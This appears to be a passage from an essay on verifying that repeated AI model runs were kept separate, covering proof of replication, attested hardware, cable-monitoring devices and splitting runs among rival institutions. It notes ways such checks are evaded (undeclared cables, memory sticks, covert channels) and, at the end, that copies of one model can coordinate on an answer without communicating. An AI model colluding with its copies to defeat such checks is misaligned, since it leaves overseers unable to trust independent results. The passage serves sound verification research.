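Storage networks face a similar problem, since a company paid to store three copies of a file might keep one and claim to have three. *Proof of Replication*, a technical report from Protocol Labs, the company behind the storage network Filecoin, proposes a way for a verifier to check that the copies are physically distinct. In general, the server encodes each copy with a different key, and the encoding is slow. The verifier then asks for random pieces with a short deadline, and a server that kept only one copy can't recreate the others in time. Fisch (2018) developed the theory behind such proofs in *PoReps*.

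A proof that a server stores multiple copies can't establish that AI runs were separate. A verifier can test stored copies at any time, but a finished run leaves only its text. Even for storage, the proof shows only that the server used enough space for the copies, which could all be on one disk. A similar proof for AI might show that an operator did 20 runs' worth of computation, but run 7 could have done all of its own computation after reading run 3's conclusion.

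Putting each rerun on its own machine with attested hardware comes closer to showing that the reruns were separate. An operator could use 20 such machines, each running attested software that blocks all network traffic until the machine has committed to its output. This could cover agents that use tools inside the machine, without the extra computation a proof needs. But the chips' reports are weak evidence if the operator owns the machines, and each report must cover the prompt, because the prompt could contain an earlier run's conclusion.

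Devices that monitor the cables between machines could provide more evidence. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that intercept the data passing between chips and that both sides of an international agreement have inspected. They describe it as an open research problem to confirm from this data that a cluster ran only its declared work. The task is simpler for 20 isolated machines, because there should be no traffic. But the devices can't detect data moved over an undeclared second cable or on a memory stick.

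Without proofs, the best evidence that reruns were separate is often who carried them out. If four rival institutions each do five of the runs, the operator can't coordinate the results without persuading its competitors to cooperate, and any of them could expose the attempt. All four must be able to run the model, which usually means it needs public weights. The rivals could also use different models, which is the only measure described here that reduces shared errors, but it may not reduce them much because developers train their models on much of the same text.

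### Why nobody can prove silence

An operator can prove that a message existed by publishing it, but to prove that no message existed, it would have to account for every possible channel, including phone calls, shared disks, staff who remember what they read, and changes in one machine's power use that another could detect.

Records can't show that reruns ran separately, even in principle. Suppose an operator shows run 3's conclusion to run 7, and run 7 writes exactly what it would have written anyway. The published record is then byte-for-byte identical to that of an operator who kept the runs apart. Exact proofs with beacon seeds can't show whether a message passed between runs, but they can show that any message would have made no difference. They can do so only when public inputs fully determine the text, which excludes runs with human participants or live web searches and any model whose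 output nobody can replay or prove exactly.

Runs can also coordinate without exchanging anything, and copies of one model don't need a prior agreement to do so. If a prompt mentions that 20 copies are answering the same question and that a clear majority would be useful, each copy can work out which answer the others are likely to choose, and choose it too.
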